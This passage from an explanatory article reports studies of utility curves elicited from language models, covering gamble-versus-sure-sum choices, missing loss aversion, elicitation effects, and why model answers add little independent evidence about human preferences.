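The models followed a different pattern when choosing between gambles and sure sums. Five of the nine, including GPT-5 nano and Kimi, took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it paid more on average than the sure sum, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it paid less. When the averages were equal, most models took the sure sum. If GPT-5 nano had followed its ratings of single sums, it would have taken a sure 14p over an even chance of £10. The models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the sums of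 money did.

The models also lacked people's usual aversion to losses. In separate ratings, eight of the nine gave gains more weight than losses, and in their choices most weighted the two about equally. Marks and Vollberg therefore warn against treating model ratings as a stand-in for human feelings.

### Where do the curves come from?

A model's curve could reflect how people value things, because its training text includes many human choices and opinions, but it could also reflect how people write. Few writers say that a £12 win felt 60 times as good as a 20p one, so a model trained to predict text is unlikely to rate them in that proportion. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the extra weight on gains may also come from how people write, since positive words are more common than negative ones across languages. The base model's ratings showed the same extra weight, so the assistant training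 is probably not the only cause, although that evidence comes from one model with slightly different prompts.

The exponent for GPT-5 nano rose from 0.16 to 0.98 when the elicitation method changed but the sums did not, so the method explains at least part of the curve's shape. Researchers could measure its effect by giving the same model several lists that share some quantities but differ in their largest one. If the value of saving 1,000 people relative to saving 10 changed with the largest quantity, the curve's shape would depend on the list.

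Even a curve that stayed the same in every format would not be independent evidence about people. The training text almost certainly includes Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, prospect theory and accounts of the bird study, so a model may produce a flattening curve by reproducing what those sources describe. Counting its answers alongside the human studies would count some of those studies twice. Agreement between models adds little evidence, because they are trained on much the same text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models grew more capable, and suggested overlapping training data as the reason.

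The models also can't fill the gap in the human data. Ann and Bob make identical choices between sums of up to $1 million, although only Bob's utility is bounded. A model trained on everything they had written about those choices would still give an answer if asked what either would do for a chance of $1 billion, but nothing in that text would distinguish Ann's preferences from Bob's at that scale.
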